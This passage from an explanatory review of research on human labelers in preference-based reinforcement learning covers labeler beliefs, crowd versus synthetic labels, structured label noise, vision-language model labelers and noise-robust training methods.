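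Training was still fairly cheap. The researchers paid each worker $7.50 in the training experiment and $3.75 in the question experiment, both at about $15 an hour. If they paid everyone who finished, including those they later excluded, each usable label cost about 25 cents with training and 17 cents with a new question.

### Fitting people to the algorithm

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues defend training people to suit an algorithm that is supposed to learn from them, on the grounds that the training changes how people express a goal, not the goal itself. For example, someone who wants the van to make money can say which clip earned more or which showed better driving, and both answers reflect that goal.

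Knox and colleagues add that no preference model will describe everyone, so some gap will remain however much researchers improve the algorithm. An accurate model may also be impractical. Partial return only requires adding up rewards, but to use regret, the algorithm has to estimate the best possible result under every reward it considers. They approximated this for the delivery game with 70 driving policies prepared in advance, but finding suitable policies would be much harder in a complex task.

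The experiments cannot show that the goal stays the same, because the researchers gave participants the goal and required them to pass a test on it. People who label according to their own values have no such fixed goal. For example, a passenger may dislike reckless driving even when nothing goes wrong, and a question about "immediate outcomes" could lead them to leave that dislike out of their answer.

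The participants' opinions also suggest that some rules distort answers more than others. After the first training experiment, they rated how often they agreed that the rule picked the better path, from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"). The average was 6.3 for regret but only 4.2 for partial return, so people trained in partial return were often giving answers they did not believe in. That is acceptable if the algorithm interprets the answers correctly, but the labels would mislead anyone who later used them as a record of what people prefer.

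The choice between these preference models has mattered less for language models so far. Most RLHF compares single answers, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that the differences largely disappear when there is only one step. They expect their methods to be more useful for training language models on longer tasks, where a labeler may see a promising start or a lucky finish.

Regret matches how people label better than partial return does, but labeling by regret requires more knowledge. A labeler can recognize a wasted move only by knowing what the agent could have achieved instead. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* is about labelers who are wrong about this.

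## What labelers believe the agent can do: a 2025 study

Suppose a car can reach a town by a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. A labeler compares a clip of the car turning onto the cliff road with a clip of it turning inland. Both clips end before the first bend. Like the researchers, the labeler wants the car to arrive quickly and safely, but mistakenly thinks it can turn sharply enough to take the bends safely, and so prefers the cliff road. The example is adapted from *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025), which Bradley Knox, the lead author of the delivery-van study, co-wrote.

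An invented example shows how much this belief matters. The car gains 10 points for arriving and loses 50 for falling. It also loses 2 points for time on the cliff road and 6 on the inland road, so the inland road is always worth 4 points. The car actually falls on 20 percent of its trips along the cliff.

| Believed chance of a fall | Value of the cliff road | Error in that value | Chance of choosing the cliff road |
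| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 8 | 12 | 98% |
| 5% | 5 | 9 | 73% |
| 20% (correct) | −4 | 0 | under 0.1% |
| 50% | −22 | 18 | under 0.1% |

The cliff road is the better choice only if the car falls on fewer than about one in 15 trips. A labeler who puts the risk at 5 percent will therefore usually choose the wrong road.

### A preference model with beliefs in it

Regret, as defined for the delivery van, assumes that the agent acts perfectly after the move in question. Dandekar and colleagues propose that labelers also consider what they think this particular agent can do. The Bradley-Terry formula still turns scores into choices, but the score of a clip can now be written as

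score(clip) = Σ [Q_B(s, a) − V_B(s)]

Here s is a situation in the clip, a is the action the agent takes in it, and the sum is over all the moves. The B stands for beliefs. Q_B(s, a) is the total reward the labeler expects if the agent takes action a and then behaves as the labeler believes it will. V_B(s) is the total reward the labeler expects from s before seeing the agent's action.

For a labeler who believes that the agent is perfect, the score is negative regret. At the fork in the road, V_B is the same for both clips and cancels out, so the choice depends on Q_B, which is 8 for the cliff and 4 for the inland road if the labeler sees no risk of a fall.

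### How far wrong beliefs can mislead the agent

The paper also proves a bound on the error of the final policy, based on how far the labeler's beliefs are from an idealized set. A simple bound follows from standard results in reinforcement learning. Let Q_I be the same quantity as Q_B, but for a labeler with ideal beliefs, which here means believing that the agent will go on to act as well as it can learn to. Let ε be the largest difference between Q_B and Q_I for any action in any situation. Let γ be the discount factor, a number just below 1 by which the algorithm multiplies rewards once for every step they lie in the future.

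Assume that labelers choose as the model predicts, and that there are enough labels to reveal which action they rate highest in every situation. Assume also that the trained agent takes that action. Then

reward of the ideal policy − reward of the learned policy ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)

The labeler can overrate the chosen action by at most ε and underrate the best one by at most ε, so the chosen action is at most 2ε worse than the best one. The agent might make such a mistake at every step, and with discounting, an endless series of steps counts as 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 100 if γ is 0.99.

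This guarantee is often weak. The labeler who sees no risk in the cliff road has an ε of 12, which allows a loss of up to 24 points for a single decision, but the actual loss is 8. An appendix to the paper gives one version for noisy preferences and another that weights the mismatch by how often the agent visits each situation, since a false belief about mountain bends does no harm if the agent never drives near a mountain.

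The bound also can't rank two labelers. Someone who thinks the car falls on half its trips is further from the truth than someone who thinks it falls on 5 percent, yet chooses the right road. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reports a similar pattern in simulations that used demonstrations instead of comparisons. The simulated demonstrators underestimated how often the agent would move in an unintended direction. The error in the inferred reward depended more on how much this belief changed their demonstrations than on how wrong it was.

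### Which beliefs trained the best agents

Dandekar and colleagues tested different beliefs with synthetic labelers, whose beliefs they could set exactly. They found that assuming the agent will act optimally is often a mistake. This supports the theory, since most real agents are imperfect and a labeler who ignores that will recommend routes like the cliff road.

In a grid world where the agent's true noise level was 0.1, however, an over-optimistic belief led to a score of 3.11 and the accurate belief to only 1.47. Accurate beliefs are therefore not always the most useful for training. This doesn't contradict the bound, which limits the worst case and assumes plenty of labels.

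One possible reason is that optimism can make labelers choose the better move more consistently. Suppose a good move is worth 2 points more than a bad one if the agent moves reliably, but only 1 point more if it often slips. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an optimistic labeler picks the good move 88 percent of the time and a realistic one 73 percent. With few labels, the optimist's labels could train the better agent, as long as the false belief doesn't change which move looks best.

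Before using this result to justify exaggerating what the agent can do, researchers would have to know which exaggerations are harmless. On the cliff road, labelers with the same optimism train the car to fall. The paper discusses the line between calibrating labelers' beliefs and manipulating them. A practical test is whether the researchers believe what they tell the labelers.

### Changing beliefs with a video or a few lines of text

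Dandekar and colleagues used CARLA, a driving simulator, to study whether real people's beliefs affect their labels. Before labeling, participants watched a priming video intended to influence what they thought the car could do. This simple intervention significantly changed their preferences.

The paper's results table gives only p-values, which measure how surprising a difference would be if the video had no effect. With enough answers, even a tiny shift can produce a small p-value. The study therefore shows that labelers' beliefs affect their choices, but not how many choices a video would change in a real project.

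A later trial gives a better idea of the size of the effect. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, asked 211 people, mostly students at Arizona State University, to help plan routes for Elfie, an elf who has to cross a grid full of holes to reach a cookie. Each participant worked with maps of either dry grass or ice, and was then randomly assigned to read either that the ground was stable and the edges were safe, or that it was extremely slippery and Elfie could fall. The text did not tell them which route to prefer. They never saw Elfie carry out a plan, so they could not check by watching whether the description was true.

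The participants chose between pairs of routes, corrected planned routes by dragging points, and placed obstacles that forced Elfie to replan. Shaheen and colleagues scored how closely the resulting routes resembled good routes for slippery ground rather than for stable ground. Their reported effects, added together, imply that the choice of text changed this score by about one standard deviation on both grass and ice. The effect did not differ significantly between the three kinds of feedback, so replacing comparisons with corrections would not solve the problem.

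Just over half of the shift on grass, and about a third on ice, was associated with a change in how likely participants thought Elfie was to slip. A single question on a five-point scale may have missed part of what people believed. Some participants may also have followed the text as if it were an instruction, although Shaheen and colleagues worded it as a description to discourage this.

The text was about the ground rather than Elfie's abilities, but it hardly matters for choosing a route whether she falls because the ice is slick or because she is clumsy.

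### Telling labelers about known limits

The first of Dandekar and colleagues' two recommendations is to tell labelers what the agent is known to be unable to do. This takes little effort. Elfie's instructions were four short statements, which a labeler can read in less time than five minutes of playing an Atari game.

Knowing what to write is harder. An engineer can measure how sharply a car turns, but labelers need to know what the agent will be able to do after training, and researchers often find that out only by training it. A vague warning is not much help, and an approximate failure rate would be more useful. Labelers who read that the car "sometimes misses sharp bends" might put the risk anywhere from 5 to 50 percent, but the right choice of road depends on whether it is above or below 7 percent.

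Giving labelers wrong information could hurt as much as giving them correct information helps. In the Elfie trial, people who saw ice but read that the ground was stable tended to believe the text. If a researcher underestimates the agent in the instructions, every labeler who reads them may become too cautious in the same way.

Labelers also have to apply what they read. Anthropic's workers in 2022 preferred some answers with broken links despite a written warning about this limit. In the Elfie trial, by contrast, the text appeared immediately before the task and was obviously relevant to every choice.

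The wording should describe the agent's limit and leave the choice to the labeler. For example, a labeler who is told "The car misses one sharp bend in ten" can weigh speed against safety. Telling the labeler to "avoid the cliff road" replaces their judgment with the researcher's, and it becomes bad advice once the car learns to take the bends.

### Showing labelers the current policy

The second recommendation is to periodically show labelers how the agent currently behaves. Christiano and colleagues already had people judge current behavior, but in clips of one or two seconds, which rarely show how a whole attempt ends. A longer demonstration can correct a belief that short clips don't correct, as when a FARPLS participant saw the robot pick up a can it had knocked over.

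Paying 20 labelers $15 an hour to watch five minutes of video each costs only $25 per round. Labelers don't need technical knowledge to watch, but someone has to choose the clips, and that choice can influence the labels.

A highlight reel would make the agent look more capable than it is, and a collection of failures would make it look less capable. Random selection avoids deliberate bias but can still mislead. If the car falls on 10 percent of its trips along the cliff, ten randomly chosen trips will include no falls 35 percent of the time, and everyone who watches the same ten will form the same false impression. Researchers can reduce this risk by showing different clips to different labelers and stating the failure rate over many trips.

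Recent clips may also be a poor guide to what the agent will eventually do. Early in training, the car might fall on half its trips along the cliff, so labelers who see this will prefer the inland road. If practice would have reduced the falls to 1 percent, the cliff road would have been worth 7.4 points, compared with 4 for the inland road, but a car that learns to avoid the cliff never gets that practice. Shaheen and colleagues similarly object to relying on observation, because a cautious person may keep the agent from ever trying the action that would show the caution was unnecessary. They add that people often keep their beliefs about risk even when they see evidence against them.

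Seeing the current policy can also change the standard people judge by. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), crowd workers trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. The workers learned that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and saw an example of that behavior. Every dog behaved as described for two rounds, then took the same safe but roundabout route. The workers rewarded improvement. On a scale from −50 to 50, they rated the first step of this route at 9.8 on average if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good.

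MacGlashan and colleagues designed an algorithm to learn from feedback that changes over time. A reward model trained on all the labels at once, by contrast, would have to fit both praise and punishment for the same step. Comparisons are less vulnerable than ratings, because a labeler who has become stricter is stricter about both clips, but they can still be inconsistent if the labeler now cares about different things.

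In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), labelers wrote their own criteria for comparing videos. As the robot improved at tasks such as folding shorts, the criteria shifted toward whatever it was still getting wrong. The paper presents this as an advantage, and it probably is one when each label comes with a named criterion. If labelers had only clicked on the better video, the data would not have shown the change.

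A program could look for each labeler's mistaken beliefs and correct those, instead of showing everyone the same clips. *What Do You Think I Think?* (2026) tested an artificial learner that tracks what its human teacher believes about it and gives feedback when those beliefs seem wrong. People taught this learner more informatively and rated its feedback as the most useful, though teaching is a different task from comparing clips. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) notes that researchers have paid less attention to how people can tell whether their feedback improved a policy.

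### Learning the goal despite false beliefs

A different approach leaves labelers' beliefs alone and tries to separate them from the goal afterward. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, score each clip as

score(clip) = R(clip) + V(end of the clip)

where R is the reward earned during the clip and V is what the labeler expects to follow. The algorithm learns both from the labels but trains the agent only on R. In the cliff example, V would absorb the labeler's misplaced confidence about the bends, and the agent could plan its route from the true goal and its own knowledge of how it drives.

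Marklund and Van Roy tested this on a grid of 25 squares with two simulated labelers. Both wanted the robot to reach the same corner, but one wrongly believed the robot could pass through an outer wall and reappear on the opposite side. The algorithm recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the reward's range, more than eight times as many labels as the delivery-van study kept.

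Fewer comparisons are enough if both clips end in the same place, because V is then the same for both and cancels out. Researchers can arrange this on a small grid, but it is much harder with recordings of a real car.

Whether the method works also depends on how labelers judge. It works for those who add what the agent has earned to what they expect it to earn next, and for those who count only what it has earned. It can fail for those who judge by regret and have false beliefs. The workers in the delivery-van study fell between these groups, since they adjusted for the van's starting position about half as much as they would have if they had judged purely by regret.

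## How much wrong labels harm the trained agent

Instructions, tests and training for labelers take time and money, and are worthwhile only if the labels they correct would have made the agent worse. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* with a crowd of 2,033 people from 46 countries. They trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run, once with the crowd's labels and once with labels from a synthetic labeler that follows the programmed score.

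### A crowd against a program

For each task, the crowd judged 200 pairs of clips in each of ten rounds. The reward model learned from 100 pairs from each round, or 1,000 labels per policy. Fifty people judged each pair, and the majority answer became the label. The crowd gave about 280,000 answers in all.

Workers read instructions to consider only what they saw in the video, followed by a description of success. The description for walking came from the 2017 contractors' sheet, and Metcalf and colleagues wrote similar ones for standing and running. Workers could also answer "tie" or "cannot tell". The paper describes no practice round or comprehension test.

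The table shows how often the crowd and the program gave the same label in the first round, when both judged the same clips. Each score is a fraction of what an agent scored when it learned directly from the programmed reward. Labeling stopped after 190,000 training steps, and training continued to 500,000.

| Task | Same label, first round | Score up to 190,000 steps, crowd / program | Score after 190,000 steps, crowd / program |
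| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stand | 71% | 0.59 / 0.60 | 0.61 / 0.96 |
| Walk | 75% | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.80 / 0.91 |
| Run | 58% | 0.40 / 0.42 | 0.53 / 0.60 |

Up to the last round, the two sets of labels trained equally good agents, although they disagreed on a quarter to two fifths of the first pairs. For running, they agreed barely more often than they would by chance. After the first round, the crowd's labels trained better agents, which scored 0.66 against 0.54 for standing and 0.87 against 0.69 for walking.

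Metcalf and colleagues explain this by the ties. An untrained robot mostly flails, so neither clip is much good, and the crowd often called the pair a tie. The program always picks a winner, however small the difference. Many of the mismatches were therefore on pairs where the answer hardly mattered.

The crowd's agents fell behind after the last round of labels. Metcalf and colleagues think that people can no longer guide a robot well once its behavior is close to the target. That explanation doesn't fit the standing task well. If the differences between behaviors had been too small to see, people should have disagreed with each other, but by the eighth round they agreed on most of the standing pairs, more than for the other two tasks. Yet over all of training, their labels matched the program's least on standing, and the standing robot ended furthest behind. People would produce this pattern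 if they shared an idea of good standing that differed from the program's. They may have misread the task, or the programmed score may reward something people don't see or care about. The results can't show which, because the programmed score both produced the synthetic labels and graded the agents.

The pictures also show that the robot the crowd trained to walk runs instead, with both feet off the ground, which the scores don't reflect. The 2017 description put movement to the right first, so workers had little reason to rate running lower.

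### Keeping only the labels people agree on

If wrong labels do harm, keeping only the pairs on which most people agree should help. Metcalf and colleagues tried this with the first round, training separate agents on the 100 pairs with the most agreement, the 100 with the least, and 100 drawn at random:

| Task | 100 random pairs | 100 pairs with most agreement | 100 pairs with least agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
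| Stand | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Walk | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Run | 1.01 | 1.08 | 0.87 |

Selecting pairs for agreement did worse than selecting them at random for standing and walking, and the small gain for running is within the normal variation between training runs. Pairs on which 50 people agree are probably the obvious ones, so the reward model learns little from them about finer differences. The test was hard for the method because agreement in the first round was poor (about 0.1 after correcting for chance) and 27 pairs were in both the top and the bottom hundred. But the result fits the 2020 summarization study, where dropping labels from workers who often disagreed with researchers did not improve the reward model either.

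### Errors that depend on what is in the clip

Most research on faulty labels uses synthetic labels and flips some of them at random. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, let the chance of an error depend on the clips instead. Write N for the probability that a labeler reverses the correct answer on a given pair. Then

P(labeler picks A) = (1 − N) × P(A over B) + N × P(B over A)

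With random flips, N is the same for every pair. With feature-dependent noise, it varies with the content of the clips.

A misreading is an extreme case of this. For the labeler who counts only speed, N is 1 wherever speed and balance conflict and 0 elsewhere. If they conflict in one pair out of five, this labeler has the same error rate as someone who flips a random fifth of the labels, but only the random flips average out.

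Li and colleagues tested several rules for where errors fall:

- **Similar clips.** Errors are likelier when the two clips are alike.
- **Torque.** Errors are likelier when the robot's joints work much harder in one clip than in the other, which can make the movement look unstable.
- **Close predictions.** Errors fall on the pairs for which the reward model currently predicts nearly equal rewards.
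- **Combinations** of close predictions with one of the other two.

These rules mostly simulate people who are confused rather than people who have the wrong goal. The torque rule is the closest to simulating a misread task, but it can reverse a correct answer in either direction, whereas someone who misreads the task always favors the same kind of clip.

The next table shows the final scores of agents trained with RIME, a method built to tolerate bad labels. RIME keeps labels that are plausible under the reward model's predictions, and discards or reverses those that are very unlikely under them. Each score is an average of five runs.

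| Where errors fall | Cheetah, 10% wrong | Cheetah, 30% | Walker, 10% | Walker, 30% | Quadruped, 10% | Quadruped, 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 652 | 473 | 848 | 363 | 575 | 313 |
| Similar clips | 585 | 381 | 777 | 517 | 443 | 214 |
| Torque | 642 | 440 | 905 | 625 | 568 | 216 |
| Close predictions | 550 | 182 | 918 | 498 | 460 | 195 |
| Similar clips and close predictions | 562 | 295 | 762 | 369 | 326 | 156 |
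| Torque and close predictions | 522 | 403 | 728 | 338 | 478 | 130 |

In Li and colleagues' tests, the agent did worse than with random flips in 20 of the 24 combinations of robot and error type when 10 percent of labels were wrong, but in only 11 of 24 when 20 percent were wrong. Single comparisons mean little, because scores often varied by more than 100 points between runs. The researchers also searched for the mixture of torque and close predictions that was hardest to handle, so the last row is closer to a worst case than a typical one.

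Structured errors are sometimes easier to handle. On the Walker, torque errors did less damage than random ones, perhaps because they shared an obvious feature that helped RIME detect them.

RIME's protection could also make results worse. With 40 percent errors of the kind that combines similar clips with close predictions, RIME scored almost exactly zero on the Cheetah, while PEBBLE, which has no defense against bad labels, scored 280. At least one method without a defense beat RIME in 94 percent of the Cheetah tests, 63 percent of the Walker tests and 56 percent of the Quadruped tests. But with 10 percent random flips on the Quadruped, RIME scored 575 and PEBBLE 268. RIME works for the errors it was designed for, but a researcher doesn't know in advance which kind of errors a set of human labels contains.

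### The same error rate with opposite results

The crowd's labels differed from the program's on up to 42 percent of pairs without harming the agents, while an error rate of only 10 percent held agents back when the errors fell on particular pairs. An invented example shows how both can be true.

Suppose a robot can walk at full speed (worth 10 points), walk slightly slower (9 points), or dash forward and fall (0 points). Of 1,000 labels, 600 compare the full-speed walk with the slower one and 400 compare the full-speed walk with the fall. In every row of the table, 300 labels are wrong.

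| Where the 300 errors fall | Wrong, slower walk | Wrong, fall | Fitted gap, full speed over slower | Fitted gap, full speed over fall | Points earned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evenly | 30% | 30% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 10 |
| Only between the two walks | 50% | 0% | 0 | very large | 9 or 10 |
| Only between walk and fall | 0% | 75% | very large | −1.10 | 0 |

In the second row, the labelers cannot see the difference in speed, so they guess. The reward model learns that the two walks are equally good, and the robot loses at most one point. In the third row, three quarters of the labelers count only speed. They correctly pick the faster walk in every pair, which teaches the robot to fall. In all three rows, the labelers agree with the researchers 70 percent of the time.

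The harm from a wrong label depends on whether the two clips are close in quality when judged by the true goal. The "close predictions" errors also fall near a tie, but only according to the reward model at that moment. Early in training, the model may score walking and falling about the same, and a wrong label then falls on the pair from which it had the most to learn.

### Language models as labelers

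Replacing people with a model that compares images would save most of the cost of labeling. Li and colleagues tried three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, a family of models from early 2025 that read images and text. The models compared pictures of a pole balancing on a cart and of a robot arm pushing a ball into a goal.

On the pole task, the smallest model's labels were wrong 46 percent of the time, close to guessing, and the largest model's less than 1 percent. An agent trained on the smallest model's labels still scored −201, where zero is best, while one trained on labels flipped at random at the same rate scored −2,237. Most of the smallest model's errors were on nearly identical pictures, such as poles leaning slightly left and slightly right. The medium model's labels were wrong 7 percent of the time and led to a worse score than random flips did, −158 compared with −22. Li and colleagues ran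 the larger models only once each, so this reversal may be luck.

On the ball task, error rates ranged from 30 to 46 percent and no agent learned the task. One error was dangerous because a labeler that regularly made it would penalize the arm for succeeding. The ball was already in the goal, where it was hard to see, but the model judged it to be out of view and preferred the other picture.

Newer models interpret images much better than these, but when a single model labels everything, there are no other labels to contradict it if it misreads the prompt. *TREND* (2025) reports error rates of up to 40 percent for such labels and trains three reward models, each of which selects plausible labels for the others. It also uses a few expert demonstrations, which provide information about the goal independently of the labels.

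### Algorithms in place of better instructions

Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, note that most earlier work on preference-based reinforcement learning did not examine labeler errors. Their method rewards behavior for resembling the clips that people preferred. At various error rates, its rewards matched the programmed rewards more closely than those of competing methods did. If such methods could tolerate labels from people who misunderstood the task, researchers would not need to brief labelers.

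Methods that discount surprising labels fail when most labelers misread the task in the same way. In the third row of the example, the reward model learns to predict that labelers will choose the fall, so the surprising labels are the 100 correct ones. If a filter removes half of them, the fitted gap moves from −1.10 to −1.79, which means the reward model favors the fall even more strongly.

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, judge labelers instead of single labels. They give each labeler k a trust value α(k) and assume that

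P(labeler k picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(k) × [R(A) − R(B)]))

The algorithm learns each labeler's trust value together with the reward. It follows labelers with positive values, ignores those with a value of zero, and reverses the answers of those with negative values. The usual models of labelers have no such negative coefficient.

In simulations with four labelers, the method found the right reward in all 200 runs when three were reliable and one consistently favored the worse clip, but in none when only one was reliable and the other three favored the worse clip. With ten labelers, it succeeded about 99 percent of the time whenever the reliable ones outnumbered those who favored the worse clip, and did little better than chance when the numbers were equal.

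No algorithm can determine from the labels alone whether most labelers are right or wrong. Reversing the reward and every labeler's trust value together leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so the labels fit both possibilities equally well, and any algorithm must rely on an assumption about which is true. Only someone who knows the goal can settle the question, for example by labeling a few of the pairs where a misreading would lead to the wrong choice.

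The method can be very useful when most labelers are reliable. On a simulated task in which a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, with one opposed labeler in four, the arm trained with this method succeeded about 85 percent of the time. An arm trained with RIME succeeded about half as often, and one trained with PEBBLE almost never did. In three of four matched comparisons with few labels, an opposed labeler even helped more than one who answered at random, because the algorithm could reverse the opposed labeler's answers.

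But a labeler who misreads a task seldom gets every pair wrong. The labeler who counts only speed is right four times out of five, and would therefore keep a positive trust value. When Hosseini and colleagues simulated a labeler who went against the goal only a quarter or half of the time, the trust value ended near zero or slightly positive. The algorithm then gives all of that labeler's answers less weight, including the correct ones, and never corrects the wrong answers about balance. A trust value that depends on the situation might correct them, but Hosseini and colleagues leave that to later work. They also warn that if labelers disagree because they hold different values, reversing a minority's answers would override legitimate preferences.

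*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) estimates the chance that each pair of language model answers was labeled wrongly, based on the answers' length, how predictable their text is, and how far apart the model rates them. If the estimate exceeds one half, training can push the model toward the answer that the labeler rejected. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 10 percent more flipped labels can reduce a model's win rate by 30 percent, so such corrections could be valuable.

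Their method assumes that labelers first judge by the true intention and that something else, such as distraction, then corrupts the label. But labelers who misread the task judge by the wrong intention from the start. The estimate also uses only how much the answers differ in length, not which one is longer, so it can learn that labels are unreliable when lengths differ, but not that labelers always choose the longer answer.

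Robust methods can therefore reduce the need for instruction, because they can tolerate slips, careless workers and a few people who have the task backward. The goal still needs explaining when many labelers are likely to misread it in the same way. All of the tests above that compared robust methods used simulated errors.

### Recent tests with real people

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that using human labels instead of synthetic ones did little harm on average. The agents learned from existing recordings and only ten labeled pairs per task, from which a program guessed the labels of thousands of other pairs. Four people without a robotics background labeled clips for four robot arm tasks, and an earlier project supplied human labels for three sets of recordings of walking and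 hopping robots. Across all seven, agents trained on human labels scored 75.5 on average, compared with 78.6 for those trained on synthetic labels.

For comparison, Luu and colleagues also used a standard learning algorithm to train agents on the same recordings with bad rewards. Averaged over the seven sets, agents scored about 82 with the true reward, 54 with random rewards, and 25 with the true reward reversed. Random rewards did far less harm than reversed ones. Agents trained with them kept much of their ability because they could still copy the behavior in the recordings.

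The average hides a poor result on one set of walking recordings, where agents trained on human labels scored 91, compared with 108 for synthetic labels and 101 for agents whose reward was always zero. The human labels seem to have been worse than none, although the scores varied by about 7 points between runs. With ten labels, a single misjudged pair is a tenth of the program's information about the goal, and the program extends that mistake to thousands of pairs that nobody has looked at.
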